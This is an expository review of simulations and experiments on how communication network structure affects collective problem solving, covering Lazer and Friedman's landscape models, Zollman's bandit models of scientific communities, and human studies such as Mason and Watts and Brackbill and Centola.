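The line kept its diversity much longer than the full network. At round 16, agents in the line still held about 13 distinct solutions, while the full network was down to one or two after the first round. This is because 99 agents in the full network copy the best starting solution in the first round, while the agent that holds it sees nothing better and flips a digit. All 100 agents then have the same solution if the flip fails, and there are two solutions if it succeeds. Either way, the group has lost the other 99 starting solutions, including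 any from which single changes would have led to the global optimum.

The full network keeps improving for a while. Once all 100 agents hold the same solution, none has anything better to copy, so they all experiment. With only twenty digits to flip, they will usually try every possible single change between them, and in the next round everyone copies the best result. Each round of experiments produces new variants, but they lie close to the shared solution and soon disappear. The group therefore acts like a single hill climber that starts from the best of 100 random places and takes the steepest step it can find, which explains its early lead. It stops at the first local optimum it reaches, where 100 agents can do no more than one agent could.

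In the line network, agents improve several different solutions at once. A solution can spread by at most one agent in each direction per round, so by round 16 no starting solution can have reached more than 33 agents. The group must therefore still contain descendants of at least four starting solutions, and in the simulations it had many more. Agents in one part of the line can improve a solution that started badly before a better one arrives from elsewhere. When two solutions meet, agents are comparing versions that have been improved over many rounds, whereas agents in the full network compare the random starting solutions and keep only one.

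The round at which the line takes the lead depends partly on the skewed scores. In the bakery example, the owners who see only their neighbours are behind after the first round on the ordinary scale. When scores are raised to the eighth power, they are already ahead, with an expected average of 0.14 against 0.10, because Gus's chance of finding the best solution then counts for much more. Round 18 is therefore specific to this landscape and scoring method, and we can infer little from it about how long a real group should wait.

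Boroomand and Smaldino (2023) found the same long-run result in *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*. They also had 100 agents copy their best neighbour or else flip one digit, but the agents acted one at a time in random order. They used a more rugged landscape, with K = 10, and compared a line, a full network and a ring in which each agent has four connections. Better-connected groups agreed sooner and ran fewer experiments, but they ended with worse solutions. The two studies are not fully independent, since Boroomand and Smaldino also raised scores to the eighth power and built on code that another researcher had shared.

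### Networks between the extremes

Few real groups are arranged as a line or a full network, so Lazer and Friedman also tested random networks, in which agents are connected by chance. They varied the number of connections and found that performance followed an inverted U. Groups with very few connections ended with poor solutions, groups with somewhat more did best, and performance fell again as connections increased further.

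The poor results at the sparse end came from broken networks, in which some agents have no path to others. If each pair of agents has a 2% chance of being connected, an agent has about two neighbours on average, as in the line. But about 13 or 14 of the 100 agents will have no connections, and others will belong to small groups cut off from the rest. A good solution found elsewhere in the network can never reach these agents. At a 5% chance, fewer than one agent on average has no connections.

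When Lazer and Friedman counted only unbroken networks, the inverted U disappeared, and sparser networks did better in the long run at every density. So the best long-run results come from networks that spread findings slowly but eventually to everyone.

Adding connections to a random network gives each agent more solutions to compare and also shortens the paths between agents. To separate these effects, Lazer and Friedman kept the number of connections constant and rewired some of them, which changes the path lengths. For example, when 100 agents form a ring and each is connected to the two nearest agents on each side, the average path length is 12.9. Placing the same 200 connections at random reduces it to between three and four, although agents still have four neighbours on average.

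Shorter paths again went with worse solutions in the long run, even though the agents had no more connections than before. To preserve diversity, a manager would therefore have to consider who is connected to whom as well as how many contacts people have. A few links between distant departments could spread a finding through the firm almost as fast as many extra meetings within each department.

### How the best network depends on the deadline

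Efficient networks do better early and inefficient ones do better late, so the best network depends on when the group has to stop. Lazer and Friedman compared levels of connectivity after 10, 15, 25 and 55 rounds. The longer the group had, the less connected the best network was, from dense networks at 10 rounds to sparse ones at 55.

At the intermediate deadlines, performance again formed an inverted U, but for a different reason than in broken networks. Every agent in a line will eventually receive the best solution, but it may not do so before the deadline. A solution can have reached at most 21 agents in a line after 10 rounds, and at most 51 after 25. Even after 55 rounds, it can have reached everyone only if it started near the middle. At a deadline of 25 rounds, a line may therefore contain an excellent solution that half its agents haven't seen, while a full network has already settled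 on a mediocre one. A moderately connected network has had time both to improve several solutions and to spread the best of them.

This part of the result also depends on the measure of success. Lazer and Friedman averaged the scores of all the agents, which is sensible if every branch of a firm has to use its own solution. A research group that needs only one good design could instead pick the best of its members' solutions at the deadline. It would lose less from slow communication, because it wouldn't matter how many members had adopted the winning design.

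### Slower and less accurate copying

A group can also slow the spread of solutions without changing its network. Lazer and Friedman compared rates of 100%, 50%, 20% and 10% for what they called velocity, the share of rounds in which agents look at others' solutions. High velocity, like an efficient network, led to better solutions in the short run and worse ones in the long run. Velocity therefore acts much like the socialization rate in March's model.

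At a velocity of 10%, an agent compares its solution with its neighbours' in one round out of ten on average and experiments on its own in the other nine. Even in a full network, most agents can then try several changes before their first comparison, so they have moved part of the way towards their own local peaks before they copy a better solution. Low velocity also slows the spread of solutions through a network. In a line, each step takes about ten rounds instead of one, so a group with a sparse network and low velocity would need a very long time to agree.

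Errors in copying had a similar effect. Lazer and Friedman ran the model with an error rate of 20%, so agents often copied solutions imperfectly. Most errors make a good solution worse, which lowers the average early on. But they also leave agents with different versions of the same solution, some of them several digits away from the original. An error can therefore move an agent off a local optimum that no single flip would improve, and in the long run the group did better with errors than without.

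Boroomand and Smaldino studied copying errors in more detail. In their model, an agent that copies a better solution keeps each of its own digits with a probability, the error level, that they varied from 0 to 0.5. The agent ends up with a mixture of the two solutions. If the solutions differ in ten digits and the error level is 0.2, the agent copies eight of those digits on average and keeps two of its own. The mixture may be worse than either original, since the digits depend on one another, but it lets the agent search from a solution that nobody has tried yet.

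On the rugged landscape, more errors led to better final solutions, but the search took longer and required more effort. Large errors could even reverse the ranking of the networks. The errors alone then kept the agents' solutions different, so a dense network could spread good solutions without making them all the same. In a sparse network, good solutions spread slowly and changed along the way, and the group often reached the limit of 200 rounds without agreeing or finding a good solution. A sparse network therefore helps only when nothing else keeps the group's solutions diverse enough.

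### Easy problems and hard ones

Fast networks do no harm when the problem has only one peak. Lazer and Friedman tested this by setting K to 0, so each digit has a best value regardless of the others. Copying then only speeds up the search, because the agents can reach the global optimum from any starting solution.

Boroomand and Smaldino likewise found that with K = 0, all groups reached the global optimum, and better-connected groups reached it sooner and with fewer experiments. Moderate copying error could speed up the search on this landscape, probably because it let agents change several digits at once in the right direction.

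Lazer and Friedman found that fast networks lost in the long run even at K = 1, when each digit depends on one other. This is possible because a single dependency per choice can create a second peak, as it did in the bakery landscape. Fast networks can therefore lose on problems that aren't extremely complicated, but only if improving a solution step by step can lead to a dead end.

Outside a simulation, a group can get some idea of which kind of problem it has by letting several people work separately from different starting points. If they all reach the same answer, the problem may have a single peak, in which case fast sharing would have done no harm. If each person refines their answer until no small change improves it, and the answers still differ in quality, the problem has local optima.

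### What happens if agents try something radically new

How much an efficient network harms long-run performance depends on how the agents explore. Lazer and Friedman acknowledged that their result might not hold if agents regularly tried something radically new, because a group could then leave a local optimum it had already converged on.

Boroomand and Smaldino let some of their agents flip between one and five random digits at a time and keep the result if it scored higher. On the rugged landscape, groups of these agents ended with better solutions than groups whose agents flipped one digit. They also did better than groups whose agents tried five separate single flips per round and kept the best, so the benefit came mostly from the larger changes, not just from the extra effort.

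Boroomand and Smaldino write that bold agents will always find the global optimum eventually, although it may take arbitrarily long. Strictly speaking, this holds only if every solution other than the global optimum has a better one within five digits. Each solution has 21,699 others within five digits, compared with 20 within one digit, so a bold agent can get stuck on far fewer solutions, but it would still get stuck on one that is better than all 21,699.

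Escaping can also take a very long time. If the only better solution differs in five particular digits, a bold agent has about a 1 in 133,000 chance of finding it on each try. A hundred agents who all hold the same solution would need more than 1,300 rounds on average, while the longest deadline that Lazer and Friedman compared was 55 rounds. Radical experiments therefore remove the harm of early agreement only if they succeed often enough before the deadline. Random changes of five digits seldom do, but a person who understands why a solution works might choose large changes much better than chance.

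The rule also allows agents only to copy or ignore a solution they see. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) found that inefficient networks still did better when agents mostly copied, but that efficient ones did better when agents mostly worked together on solutions none could have found alone. Lazer and Friedman's result therefore applies most directly to groups whose members adopt the best answer they can see and then refine it in small steps.

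## Choosing between options when the evidence is noisy

Agents in Lazer and Friedman's model see exactly how good a solution is, but most real trials give only a noisy signal. A doctor who tries an excellent new drug on twenty patients may see poor results by chance. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, modelled scientists who choose between two options using this kind of evidence. He found that bad luck can lead a group to abandon the better option permanently, and that the risk is higher when everyone sees everyone's results.

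### The bandit problem

Statisticians call such a choice a bandit problem, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces machines that pay out at different rates, and he can learn a machine's rate only by playing it, so exploration may cost him money.

Zollman adapted a version by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In medical terms, doctors have an old treatment, which everyone knows to succeed half the time, and a new one, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + d or 0.5 − d. They don't know which. Each doctor has a belief p, the probability she assigns to the new treatment being better, and the starting beliefs are random numbers between 0 and 1. According to Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, who later rebuilt the model, Zollman set d at only 0.001. In each round, every doctor does the following:

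1. She gives 1,000 patients the new treatment if her belief is above 0.5, and the old one otherwise.
2. She sees her own results and those of the doctors connected to her.
3. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Bayes' rule gives the new belief as

p′ = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

where a is the probability of the observed results if the new treatment is better, and b is their probability if it is worse. For a batch of trials of the new treatment, this amounts to multiplying the odds p/(1 − p) by

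((0.5 + d)/(0.5 − d))^(successes − failures).

With d = 0.001, a batch with 485 successes and 515 failures multiplies the odds by 0.89, which lowers a belief of 0.52 to 0.49. Even when the new treatment is better, about 46% of batches contain more failures than successes and so lower the belief.

A run ends when every doctor is more than 99.99% sure that the new treatment is better, or when every doctor has gone back to the old one. Once they have all gone back, they never return to the new treatment, because the old treatment's success rate is already known and using it reveals nothing about the new one. In Zollman's simulations the new treatment is always better, so a group that goes back has made a mistake. If the new treatment were worse, a group that adopted it would not make a lasting mistake, because doctors who used it would keep producing evidence against it until they gave it up.

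### A better treatment lost in one round

Zollman illustrates the danger with four researchers, A, B, C and D, who initially assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to the new treatment being better than the old one. C and D therefore test the new treatment, while A and B use the old one. The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to go slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

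If all four see both results, D's belief becomes

0.66 × 0.4² / (0.66 × 0.4² + 0.34 × 0.6²) = 0.46.

D was the most optimistic of the four, so now nobody believes in the new treatment or will test it again. The chance of two such results from a better treatment is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

Suppose instead that the four form a ring with C and D opposite each other. Neither C nor D sees the other's result, but A and B see both.

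| Researcher | Belief at the start | After one round, everyone connected | After one round, ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

D has seen one bad result instead of two, so she keeps testing the new treatment. If each further test has a 60% chance of favouring it, she has at least a one in three chance of never giving it up. If she doesn't give it up, her results will persuade A and B, and C will learn from them. The ring doesn't guarantee this, since one more bad result would stop D too. If C and D had been neighbours, the ring would have abandoned the treatment as quickly as the fully connected group did.

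Zollman's researchers had only two options and could switch between them at any time, so there was no local optimum to trap them. None of them reasoned badly, either. Premature convergence requires only that agents stop testing the option that looks worse, and that they learn nothing about the dropped option from the one they keep. Huang argues in *Landscapes and Bandits* that landscape models and bandit models fit a single framework, but the remedies differ. A group on a local optimum needs to try a larger change than it usually does, whereas Zollman's researchers needed more trials of a treatment they already had.

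### Full network, wheel and ring

Zollman compared a full network, a wheel and a ring over 10,000 runs for each network size. In the ring, which he calls a cycle, each agent sees two neighbours. The wheel is a ring with one agent in the middle whom all the others can see.

Agents in the ring settled on the better treatment most often, followed by those in the wheel and then the full network. With ten agents, about 97% of runs succeeded in the ring and about 89% in the full network. The full network was fastest, followed by the wheel and then the ring. Adding agents made the full network faster and the ring slower, because information has to travel further around a larger ring.

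The full network does worse than the wheel, even though it lacks the wheel's central agent, who can mislead the whole group with one unlucky batch. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six agents and found that the share of possible connections in use predicted failure better than any other common measure. How unequally the connections were distributed made no difference.

He then compared the full network of six with the most reliable network of that size. After disappointing results, four times as many agents changed treatment in the full network as in the other. When only one agent was still testing the new treatment, the full network was almost three times as likely to have no one testing it in the next round. The last tester in a full network has usually seen all the bad results that discouraged the others, so her belief is close to 0.5 and one more bad batch is enough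 to make her stop.

Zollman later offered the history of peptic ulcers as a real case. Around 1900, some doctors suspected bacteria and others excess acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, reportedly with success, but couldn't get his results published. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the explanation decades later and received the 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

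The case shows how one widely read study can end a line of research even when everyone behaves reasonably. It fits the model only in part. In the model, a bad start comes from bad luck, and more trials always correct it. Palmer's error came from using a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, so anyone who repeated his study in the same way would probably have made the same error.

### Stubborn beliefs

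Having members who are hard to discourage can also keep a group from abandoning a promising option. Zollman showed this in 2010 with a version of the model in which agents don't know the success rate of either option. An agent's belief about an option is a beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates with two parameters, α and β. Her best estimate of the rate is α/(α + β). After s successes in n trials, α becomes α + s and β becomes β + n − s. The starting values therefore act like successes and failures she has already seen, and the larger they are, the more stubborn she is.

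Suppose two agents both estimate a treatment's success rate at 0.6 and the alternative's at 0.5. For the treatment, the first agent has α = 3 and β = 2, and the second has α = 3,000 and β = 2,000. Both then see the treatment succeed in 480 of 1,000 trials. The first agent's estimate falls to 0.48, so she switches. The second agent's estimate falls only to 0.58, and she would need more than 25 such batches in a row to switch.

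When Zollman drew the starting parameters from between 0 and 4, the ring again did better than the wheel, and the wheel better than the full network. He then made groups of seven more stubborn by raising the upper limit. At a limit of around 3,000, the three networks did about equally well. At higher limits, the full network did by far the best, because its agents no longer gave up the better option too soon and could use everyone's data.

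The ring got worse because its agents were now both stubborn and poorly informed. In a full network of seven, an agent sees up to seven batches of results per round, but in a ring she sees at most three, too few to overturn a strong opinion in reasonable time. Many of these groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure. Some might have agreed in a longer run, but he already considered 10,000 rounds extreme. Stubbornness or limited communication alone keeps agents testing both options for long enough, but combining them can keep a group divided indefinitely.

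### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman wrote in 2007 that the three networks ranked in the same order at every setting of the model. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this with at least 10,000 runs per setting and found no detectable difference in most settings. In the table below, the middle column is calculated by simple arithmetic, and the last column gives the ring's lead over the full network when each has ten agents.

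| Success rate of the better option (the other is 0.5) | Chance that 1,000 trials show more failures than successes | Ring's lead in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | about 8 percentage points |
| 0.51 | 25% | under 2 points |
| 0.525 | 5% | none |

The ring's lead disappears because the full network stops making mistakes. When a batch of results rarely misleads anyone, the ring has little misleading evidence to contain and only delays the spread of accurate evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the full network overtake the ring in this model, so the ring's advantage may persist at a level too small for their simulations to detect.

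They also found a larger lead when agents ran fewer trials per round, so the range is wider than it appears from a success rate of 0.501. For a small difference d in success rate, the strength of the evidence from n trials depends only on n × d². Ten trials with a difference of one percentage point therefore provide as little evidence as 1,000 trials with a difference of a tenth of a point. Similarly, the threshold of 0.525 for batches of 1,000 corresponds to roughly 0.75 for batches of ten. Doctors who reconsider after every ten patients could abandon a treatment that is several percentage points better.

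Group size also matters. With 100 agents and a success rate of 0.501, the full network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. The full network took 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977, so the ring needed almost a hundred times as long for a gain of less than one percentage point.

Rosenstock and colleagues attribute the full network's success at this size to the amount of data that a large group produces, but the spread of starting beliefs would almost explain it by itself. Everyone in a full network sees the same results, so the most optimistic agent is the last to give up. If she starts out 90% confident that the new treatment is better, or at odds of 9 to 1, she stops only after results that are at least nine times as probable under "worse" as under "better". A better treatment produces such results in at most one run in nine, because their probability under "worse" can't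 exceed 1.

A larger group is likely to include a more optimistic member. Averaged over random starting beliefs, this limit on the failure rate is about 1/(N − 1) for N agents, or 11% for ten agents and 1% for 100. The simulated failure rates are close to this, at about 11% and 0.88%. If all members start at 0.6, a larger group has no member who is more optimistic, so the limit is 67% at any size, although large batches of data keep the actual failure rate below it.

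### Whether to restrict results or to keep testing

Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to restrict the flow of data exactly when good data are scarce. They would rather agents kept investigating both options, or that there were a standard for how much evidence a group needs before it drops one. Either way, everyone could still use all the results.

Work by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), which Rosenstock and colleagues re-examined, supports continued testing. Their agents choose the option with the best average so far, but with a fixed probability they try the other one. In groups of eight, the ring did better than the full network when this probability was 5%, but worse when it was 35%. The difference between the networks again shrank as the better option became easier to recognize.

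*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) explains that an agent who keeps testing an option that looks worse bears the expected loss herself, while everyone who sees the result benefits. Agents left to themselves may therefore explore too little, much as members of March's organization have no private reason to learn slowly. A sparse network avoids this problem. Each agent does what she thinks best, but agents have seen different results, so some of them stay with each option. However, someone has to decide who may see which results, and the group learns more slowly.

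Zollman now agrees that diversity has little value when the problem is easy. The remaining disagreement is about how many real problems are hard enough for diversity to help. Rosenstock and colleagues don't claim to know, and they say the models are too simple to show which settings match a given scientific community. They conclude that people should worry less about the effect, but they don't deny that it can occur.

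Other changes to the model give mixed results. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* replaced several of Zollman's simplifying assumptions, including how scientists judge which theory to work on, and found that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on the context. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite a model in which some agents try to persuade the others of a fixed view regardless of the evidence. In that model, better-connected groups did better.

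Two papers also reassess the value of stubbornness. *Let's not agree to disagree* argues that scientists can get at least part of its benefit in less harmful ways, and that stubbornness is useful only in people who will eventually change their minds. *Ignorance in Social Networks (2023)* found that rational inquirers who discount good evidence take longer to reach a correct consensus.

Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, found that unlimited sharing can do harm for a different reason. Each of their 100 agents starts with one piece of evidence and no new evidence arrives, so there are no trials to abandon. The agents share their best evidence honestly and update by Bayes' rule. When they mostly met others with similar beliefs, those who started with misleading evidence passed it to one another, and the group split further into opposed camps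 the more evidence agents could exchange at each meeting. When agents met regardless of belief, exchanging a lot of evidence at each meeting brought them all towards the truth. Wide sharing was then safe because, unlike in Zollman's model, the agents' beliefs did not affect how much evidence there was to share.

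## Experiments with networked groups of people

Lazer and Friedman's agents copy a better solution whenever they see one, but people may distrust a neighbour's result, try an idea of their own first or copy only part of a solution. Several researchers have therefore placed people on artificial networks and measured how well they solve a problem together. Each participant works at a computer and sees only the results of the people the experimenter has connected to her, so the experimenter can change the network and keep everything else the same. Efficient networks did worse in some experiments, as Lazer and Friedman predicted, but better in the largest one.

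### Problems with one peak and with several

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had people guess numbers to find the one that a hidden rule scored highest. Participants saw the scores for their own guesses and their network neighbours' guesses and scores. When the scores had a single peak, groups found it fastest if everyone could see everyone else's guesses. When there were also lower peaks, groups found the best number fastest in a small-world network, where most connections are local but a few long-range links join distant parts.

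Both results fit Lazer and Friedman's model. But the experiment doesn't show that the slowest network is best, because the long-range links in a small-world network shorten its paths. Mason, Jones and Goldstone also compared how soon groups found the best number, which favours networks that pass on findings reasonably fast. Lazer and Friedman's main claim is about how good a group's solutions are after plenty of time.

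### Searching for oil on eight networks

Mason and Watts (2012) ran a larger test in *Collaborative learning in networks*, with 256 web-based experiments of 16 people each. The players searched a desert map for hidden oil in a game called Wildcat Wells. In each of 15 rounds, all players simultaneously chose a point on the map and earned a score that depended on the oil there. Before choosing again, a player could see her own earlier choices and scores and those of her three neighbours. Mason and Watts designed the maps to reward exploration, so that inefficient networks would have the advantage if the theory was right.

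They used eight networks in which every player had three neighbours, but the average path length ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. Players therefore received the same amount of information directly, and the networks differed only in how the connections were arranged. Lazer and Friedman had done much the same in their simulations when they rewired a network without adding connections.

Groups in the efficient networks earned more, and Mason and Watts found no evidence that inefficient networks were better. They concluded that the simulations made a plausible but wrong assumption about how people behave.

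### Why fast communication did not hurt the oil searchers

Suppose a player has scored 40 and sees that a neighbour has scored 70. An agent in Lazer and Friedman's model would move to exactly the neighbour's point. A player in Wildcat Wells could do the same, try a point nearby, or search a different part of the map for a higher score. According to He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, Mason and Watts attributed their result to this freedom. People copied only some of the time and inexactly, so groups stayed diverse enough to benefit from fast communication.

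He and colleagues, who mainly studied language models on the same eight networks, also measured how people had behaved in the original games. They counted a choice as copying if it lay within three grid units of a neighbour's previous choice, on a map about 100 units wide. By this measure, 54% of players' choices after the first round were copies. The figure probably overstates imitation, because it includes players who stayed where they were, close to a neighbour.

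By the last round, the players had moved towards the same region but were still trying different points within it. The average distance between two players' choices fell from 43 units in the first round to 10 in the last, compared with about 52 for points chosen at random.

Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) point out in *Facts and Figuring* that groups in Mason and Watts's efficient networks explored more than groups in the inefficient ones, the reverse of what the simulations had found. They suggest that the cause was clustering, the extent to which a person's neighbours are also connected to each other. In a clustered network, a player's neighbours can see and copy one another, so she is more likely to find several of them at the same spot. She may take their agreement as a sign that the spot is good and join them. Such agreement doesn't affect Lazer and Friedman's simulated agents, which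 look only at the highest score.

Players also had a strategic reason to copy. *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation* (Mason, Suri and Watts, 2014) treats the game as a social dilemma in which each player is tempted to leave the exploring to the others. Many people played repeatedly, so the researchers could study the effect of experience. Experienced players cooperated more in the early rounds and stopped cooperating more abruptly towards the end.

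If cooperation here means exploring for the group's benefit, experienced players came close to transient diversity without anyone arranging it. They searched while there was still time to use a discovery, then moved to the best place they knew. Mason and colleagues warn that they didn't design the experiments to study learning. People who choose to play many games may differ from those who play once. The analysis tries to separate this difference from the effect of learning, but they treat its findings as hypotheses for later experiments to test.

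### How secure the result is

He and colleagues re-analysed 232 of the human games, from 29 sessions in which a group played once on each of the eight networks. They fitted a straight line relating a game's average payoff per player per round to the network's average path length. Each additional step in average path length went with a payoff 4.65 points lower, a difference of about 7.8 points between the most and least efficient networks.

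The strength of the evidence depends on what counts as one observation:

| Unit of analysis | Observations | Slope | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 232 | −4.65 | 1.79 | 0.010 |
| Network | 8 | −4.65 | 2.21 | 0.082 |

The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if path length made no difference. It was 1% when each game was treated as a separate observation. When He and colleagues averaged the games on each network and compared the eight averages, it rose to 8.2%, above the conventional threshold of 5%.

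The difference arises because path length is a property of the network, and there were only eight networks. Playing another hundred games on them would measure the eight averages more exactly, but wouldn't show whether a ninth network with the same path length would perform similarly. The comparison by network is therefore more relevant to a general claim about path length. He and colleagues note, however, that it discards real variation between sessions and leaves very few data points.

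Even the weaker analysis counts against Lazer and Friedman's prediction on this task. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the eight-network figures runs from about −10 to +1 points per step, so the data are compatible with no effect or a very small advantage for inefficient networks, but hardly with a large one.

Comparing the eight networks also can't establish that path length was the cause, because He and colleagues report that other measures, including clustering, rank the networks in much the same order. The inefficient groups may have done worse because findings travelled slowly, because tight clusters encouraged people to copy, or both.

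### Finding facts and finding answers

Shore and colleagues separated the search for information from the search for an answer, which Wildcat Wells combines. Groups of 16 had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target was, and where and when it would happen. Each participant began with two clues and could search once a minute for more in a collection of 69 to 83 facts. Participants could also pass clues to their neighbours, add comments, record their own answers and look at their neighbours' answers. For each of the four questions, they earned 15 cents a minute while their recorded answer was correct, but they did not find out during the game which answers were correct.

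The experiment had 51 runs with 352 people, on four networks:

| Network | Structure | Runs | Clustering (0 to 1) | Steps between the furthest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveman | Four tight groups of four, with a few links between them | 17 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Hierarchy | Four tight groups in a centralized arrangement | 11 | 0.73 | 5 |
| Rewired caveman | Caveman network with some links moved to make shortcuts | 14 | 0.30 | 3 |
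| Ring | Each person connected to two others | 9 | 0 | 8 |

Clustering helped groups find facts. People in the caveman network didn't search more often than those in the rewired version, but they duplicated less of each other's work. Shore and colleagues estimated that in a first game, a caveman group found each fact 4.0 times on average, compared with 4.2 in a rewired group and 4.8 in a ring. Members of a tight group knew which facts the others already had, so they could look for different ones.

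The same closeness made their answers more alike. A caveman group recorded about 35 different theories in a first game, while the rewired and ring groups each recorded about 41. People in more clustered positions copied more of their neighbours' theories, and the theories they copied were more likely to be wrong. These findings about positions are correlations between individuals, and Shore and colleagues found no significant difference in copying between whole networks.

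The ring and the rewired caveman network had the longest and shortest distances of the four, yet their groups produced almost the same number of theories. Distance alone, which matters so much in Lazer and Friedman's model, therefore doesn't explain how diverse the answers were. These two networks both had low clustering.

In a first game, the 16 members of a caveman group together earned an estimated $3.92 a minute, compared with $3.66 for hierarchies, $3.56 for rewired groups and $3.26 for rings. The difference between caveman groups and hierarchies was not reliable. The rings' low earnings are hard to interpret because their members had only two neighbours each. The caveman and rewired networks are easier to compare because people had about 3.5 neighbours in both.

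In that comparison, the network with the longer paths did better, as Lazer and Friedman would predict, but apparently not for the reason they gave, because its groups had less diverse theories. Shore and colleagues connect the clustered groups' success with a better search for facts, which mattered a lot in a puzzle that required between two and ten clues for each part of the answer. The loss of diversity might have hurt these groups more if everyone had already held all the clues and the difficulty had been to interpret them, but the experiment didn't test that case.

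### Combining separate discoveries

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) compared fully and partly connected groups of the same size on a task in which people build new solutions from earlier discoveries. In the fully connected groups, people learned from the most successful members, and the variety of solutions shrank sharply. The partly connected groups kept more variety and developed complex solutions that no fully connected group produced.

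Their result supports Lazer and Friedman's concern about lost diversity and adds another reason for it. Suppose half of a group has developed a good glue and the other half a good fabric, and the best product requires both. If everyone can see that the glue currently earns more, they may all work on glue, and nobody will develop the fabric far enough to combine it with the glue. In Lazer and Friedman's model, diversity helps only because one of the separate lines of work may lead to a higher peak, but when people can combine solutions, a line of work can be valuable even if it would never be the best on its own.

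### A competition for data scientists

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) gave Lazer and Friedman's prediction its clearest support. Brackbill and Centola recruited 180 people with training in statistics for a series of online competitions. Participants chose which variables to include in a statistical model, for example to predict the weekly sales of a large company. With 14 variables to include or leave out, there were 16,384 possible models. The usefulness of each variable depended on which others were in the model, so the problem had many local optima.

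Brackbill and Centola ran eight trials. In each, one group worked on a fully connected network and another on a ring where everyone had four neighbours, with the same problem and the same set of starting models. Seven trials had ten people in each group, and one had twenty. Participants in the fully connected network saw only the four best models in their group, so that both groups had the same amount of information to read. Each group worked for 15 rounds. According to *The Network Structure Of Collective Innovation* (Brackbill, 2017), a round took one minute, and participants earned up to $10 depending on the quality of their final model.

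In each round, a participant could add or remove one variable, or replace her model with a better one that she could see. If her own change made the model worse, the program restored the previous version. Participants therefore followed almost the same rules as Lazer and Friedman's agents, except that they could choose which variable to change and when to copy.

After the first round, the average model in the full networks was 69% better than in the rings. By the last round, the rings had a better average model and a better top model in all eight trials. If the network made no difference, all eight trials would favor the same network about 0.8% of the time (2 in 256). The top model in the rings was on average 20% better than the top model in the full networks. Four of the eight rings found the best possible model, while none of the full networks did.

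The full networks lost variety quickly. On average, 64% of their members copied the best available model in the first round. In Brackbill's earlier analysis of seven trials, when someone in a full network found the group's top model, 76% of members had it one round later, compared with 32% in a ring. People in the two networks spent the same share of their decisions on exploration, but those in the rings started from more varied models and found 36% more distinct solutions.

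These results answer the objection that the simulated effect might exist only among simple programs. Trained people with a financial incentive and statistical tools got stuck in the same way. Slightly longer paths were enough to prevent this. In the groups of ten, the average path length was 1 in the full network and 1.67 in the ring.

People might behave differently without the program's rules. The program limited experiments to one variable, made copies exact and reversed every change that made a model worse. It also showed a leader board and alerted participants when a neighbour had a better model. Brackbill and Centola chose these features to represent settings where people are under pressure to improve at every step. Brackbill reports similar results when people were not limited to small changes, and later simulations with some random moves to worse models produced the same pattern.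 The experiment therefore strongly supports the prediction for groups that search and copy in this way, but is weaker evidence of how common such groups are.

### What separates the two sets of results

The oil search and the data-science competition both lasted 15 rounds and had clearly defined scores, yet they favoured opposite networks. They differ in several other ways:

| | Mason and Watts | Brackbill and Centola |
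|---|---|---|
| Possible experiments | Any point on the map | Add or remove one variable |
| Copying | As closely as the player chose | The whole model, exactly |
| Cost of a failed experiment | A low score for that round | One round without improvement |
| Measure of success | Earnings over all 15 rounds | Quality of the models at the end |
| Average path lengths compared | 2.20 to 3.87 | 1 and 1.67, or 1 and 2.89 in the larger groups |
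| Better networks | Efficient | Inefficient |

The tasks differ most in whether a group could get trapped. An oil searcher on a mediocre field could try any other point on the map in the next round, so early agreement never made the best field impossible to find. A data scientist stuck on a local optimum could leave it only by copying someone with a better model, which was impossible once everyone in her group had the same model.

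Inexact copying also protected the oil searchers. Two players who went to the same field usually chose different points, so even a popular field received some further exploration, whereas two people in the competition who copied the same model held exactly the same solution. Inexact copying had a similar effect in Boroomand and Smaldino's simulations, where large copying errors could reverse the ranking of the networks. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, also found in simulations that the better network depends on whether people copy the most successful solution or the most common one.

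The two experiments had the same number of rounds but scored them differently, which may explain part of the conflict. The oil searchers were scored on total earnings, which favored groups that found a good field early, even if another group found a better one later. The data-science groups could start slowly without penalty because only their final models counted. The oil searchers were also still spread out when their game ended, whereas Lazer and Friedman's prediction is about what happens after fast groups run out of different solutions. Brackbill argues that more time wouldn't have helped the full networks in the data-science competition, because they were already stuck. Nobody knows whether the inefficient oil-search groups would have caught up in a longer game.

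Shore and colleagues' clustering explanation fits both experiments, because the less clustered networks did better in each. In the competition, a ring in which everyone has four neighbours has a clustering of 0.5, compared with 1 for a full network. But the explanation doesn't fit Lazer and Friedman's rewiring simulations. Random rewiring usually reduces clustering as well as shortening paths, and their agents still did worse. Clustering may therefore matter for people, who can be swayed by the number of neighbours who agree, but not for agents that always copy the highest score.

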